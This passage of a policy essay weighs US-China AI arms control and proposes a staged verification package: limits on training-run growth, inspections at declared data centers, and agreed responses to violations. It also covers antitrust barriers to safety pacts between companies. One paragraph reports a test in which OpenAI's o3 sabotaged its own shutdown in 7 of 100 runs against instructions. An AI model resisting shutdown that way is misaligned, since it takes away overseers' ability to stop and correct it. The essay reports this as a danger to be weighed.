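Some American scholars think no package could be good enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it expects to gain in two ways. It would cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It would also benefit from anything that slowed the United States, because it trails in models and hardware. They see the proposed Chinese-led organization as a way to spread technology to China and its allies and to constrain the United States with rules.

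They also think that inspection can't work. The same model can write a legal brief and plan a phishing campaign, so an inspector couldn't tell its uses apart from an inventory. Computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are what matter, and they think none of these suits inspections or ceilings. Even the current chip controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and an earlier Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

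Dodge and Hochberg also cite history. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the will to act. The Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping its arms agreements. A country that cheats also learns more about a restricted weapon than one that obeys the rules and stops working on it. They therefore want the United States to deny China chips, tools and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as it can.

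This is a strong case against a bare pause, especially because a laggard could catch up by permitted means.

It is weaker on what China wants. Amodei gave Beijing an opening in September. If Beijing had been eager to exploit a slowdown, it could have welcomed the principle and negotiated over the chips, but it called the idea fearmongering. Perhaps Beijing wants only rules that it writes itself, or expects to catch up without a pause. Either way, its behavior doesn't show the strong preference for restraint that Dodge and Hochberg attribute to it.

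Their two claims about hardware also pull against each other. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China for five to ten years, it should be able to account for many of the chips China has. If smuggling makes a count unreliable, it makes denial unreliable too. (Denial is the easier task, because it can work reasonably well while missing some chips. An inspector may need to find nearly all of them.)

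The Soviet Union's record on arms treaties is mixed, and inspection seems to explain part of the difference. Moscow cheated massively on the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors, but destroyed its medium-range missiles under the INF Treaty while inspectors watched. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. The Treaty of Versailles failed even though the other powers found Germany's violations, because they had no response they were willing to carry out. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore decide beforehand how they will respond to violations.

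Racing also does nothing about the danger that an AI model will resist being shut down. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Keeping chips from China would not stop a more capable American model from doing the same. Someone who takes that danger seriously has to count it against refusing an agreement, and Dodge and Hochberg hardly do.

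The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance must also cover countries outside a democratic coalition. It recommends a process in the UN General Assembly to design checks that work between rivals who have little trust in each other. That would give more countries a say, but two governments could probably start sooner on their own.

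### A package for a trailing state

China could make a much better offer than any made so far. It would need to order the parts so that the United States could check each one before relying on the next.

The agreement would limit only the growth of each country's largest training runs. With a limit of 1.5-fold growth a year, neither country could increase its largest run by more than about 22% in six months. Applying the same limit to both countries would keep the American lead in compute, so a trailing country that proposed the agreement just to catch up would gain little from it.

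The first agreement wouldn't slow AI much. If algorithms still improve sixfold a year, effective compute would grow 1.5 × 6 = 9-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Progress would be slower by

1 − ln 9 / ln 15 ≈ 0.19

or about a fifth, which saves roughly five weeks in six months. The main benefit would be working inspections, which both governments would need before they could agree on anything more ambitious.

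As a first step, China would publish a list of its five largest AI data centers and promise to run no large training jobs at one of them for six months, whatever the United States did. American officials would choose the site, because China could otherwise pick a data center that it used only to run chatbots and lose nothing. If they declined to choose, China would pick the largest.

China would be making a real sacrifice. A site with the capacity of 81,000 H100s, like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations about once a month if its chips ran at half their rated speed. China would therefore give up about 6 × 10²⁶ operations of training. It could still use the chips to serve customers, so it could bear the loss if Washington did nothing.

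**Inspection.** China would invite a mixed team to count the chips at that site and reduce the bandwidth between them to make large training runs there impractical. The team would stay for the full six months. China would also start publishing fingerprints of the training records at its other large sites.

Beijing's concession would be to order Chinese companies to stop unauthorized copying of American models from a set date. American companies could report suspicious accounts, and a Chinese regulator would have to answer within 30 days. Beijing wouldn't have to admit to past copying, although an admission would probably help. It wouldn't ask for chips at this stage, because doing so would confirm what American skeptics already suspect.

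A payment goes further when the scope is narrow. In the worked example with a costly step and verification, *G* was 1 and *L*, the loss from exploitation, was 1.5. With a payment worth 0.2, the leader had to be 52% sure of the laggard's sincerity. If a narrower scope halves both *G* and *L*, the required confidence becomes

(0.75 − 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.44

An official who puts the chance of sincerity at only 30% would still refuse, but a payment of 0.375 would now persuade them, down from 0.75 under the wider scope.

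**Trigger.** Before announcing anything, Chinese diplomats would ask their American counterparts what evidence would justify a matching step. Suppose both sides agreed on 60 days of inspection without an unexplained discrepancy. Once the inspectors confirmed this, the United States would have 30 days to accept the same limit on growth and open one of its own data centers. If it refused after China had met the conditions American diplomats had named, Beijing would have good reason to think Washington didn't want restraint, as in 1955. China would then let its six months run out and resume training at the site.

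The two governments could work out the details in their existing AI dialogue. IFP also wants countries with national AI institutes to jointly build the technical capacity for verification. The obstacles are political. Beijing would have to want a slower pace, and it has never said it does. Washington would have to accept a limit just after tightening its chip controls.

### Preparing for failure

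Each term would last six months and end automatically unless both governments renewed it. A leader's risk changes as chips accumulate and new presidents take office, so the leader shouldn't have to break a treaty to reconsider. Short terms do make it easier for a laggard to leave once it has what it wanted. They suit an agreement that requires little at first and adds obligations only after the checks have worked.

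| Stage | China | United States | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, six months | Ends large training at one site, admits inspectors, stops copying | Chooses the site, sends inspectors | 60 days without an unexplained discrepancy |
| 2, six months, renewable | Limits growth of its largest runs, declares all large sites | Accepts the same limit, opens one site, then more, rents computing time to China month by month | Inspectors can account for nearly all declared chips |
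| 3, six months, renewable | Limits automated AI research | Does the same | Both governments accept a method of checking it |

The computing time in the second stage would be the American concession. It partly addresses Lee's question, since China would get access to better chips as long as it complied. The third stage may never come, because nobody yet knows how to check a limit on automated research. It would still be worth writing down, since it covers the danger that worries Amodei most.

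Governments should also agree in advance on how to respond to violations. If the chip count showed a gap, the inspected country would have two weeks to explain it, and a poor explanation would lead to an inspection within a month. The other side would suspend its payments if inspectors confirmed a small violation, and could leave the agreement at once if they found a large hidden training run. Small responses matter because a government whose only option is to end the agreement may ignore minor cheating, as other powers did after Versailles. They also leave time to discover an innocent explanation. Governments could send the first questions through the incident channel from the September summit.

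The leader's last protection is its lead. Suppose the leader has stopped completely and needs two months to restart, and a cheating developer gains one month on it for every month of secret work. A six-month lead leaves four months to discover the cheating, and a nine-month lead leaves seven. If the leader has a 10% chance of detecting the cheating each month, its chance of discovering it in time is only 34% with the shorter lead and 52% with the longer one. To be 90% sure, it would need a monthly chance of 44% with the shorter lead or 28% with the longer one.

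These figures probably overstate the danger, because a laggard with less compute catches up more slowly. But they suggest that current monitoring isn't good enough for the United States to safely accept a complete halt, and that the country should begin with limits that let it keep developing AI. If the two governments later tried a halt, the leader would have to keep its staff and data centers ready to restart, or it could be as unprepared for a breakout as the United States was in 1961.

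The laggard needs protection too, because a new American administration could use China's list of data centers to target tighter export controls. Beijing should get a written promise from Washington not to use the declarations that way. Such a promise is hard to enforce, which is one more reason for China to begin with five sites that analysts can probably find from satellite images anyway.

### If the proposer is a company

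A trailing company such as Meta could follow the same order on a smaller scale. It would delay its next large model by three months, let outside evaluators confirm the delay, and offer its safety research to everyone. It can't speak for its rivals or its government, and it may lose customers and staff during the delay, but it can act within weeks.

The trigger is the hard part, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. European law can also cover agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total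 of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

An agreement among AI companies to train smaller models could look similar. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Even a public promise to slow down if a named rival does the same might look to regulators like an invitation to collude.

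A company takes less legal risk if it slows down alone, which the law generally allows, and then asks the government to require every developer to do the same. American law broadly protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. Rivals would then match the slowdown when a statute or a regulator's order required it. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from competition law, as long as a regulator supervised them and they didn't cover prices or customers.

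Asking for a law doesn't show that a trailing company is sincere, since it would benefit from a rule that held back the leaders. Meta would be more convincing if it asked for equal limits on growth, which would keep it behind, and followed them before they became law. Musk could do the same without waiting for Amodei, Altman or Congress, by publishing a limit on his company's next training run and inviting evaluators to check it.
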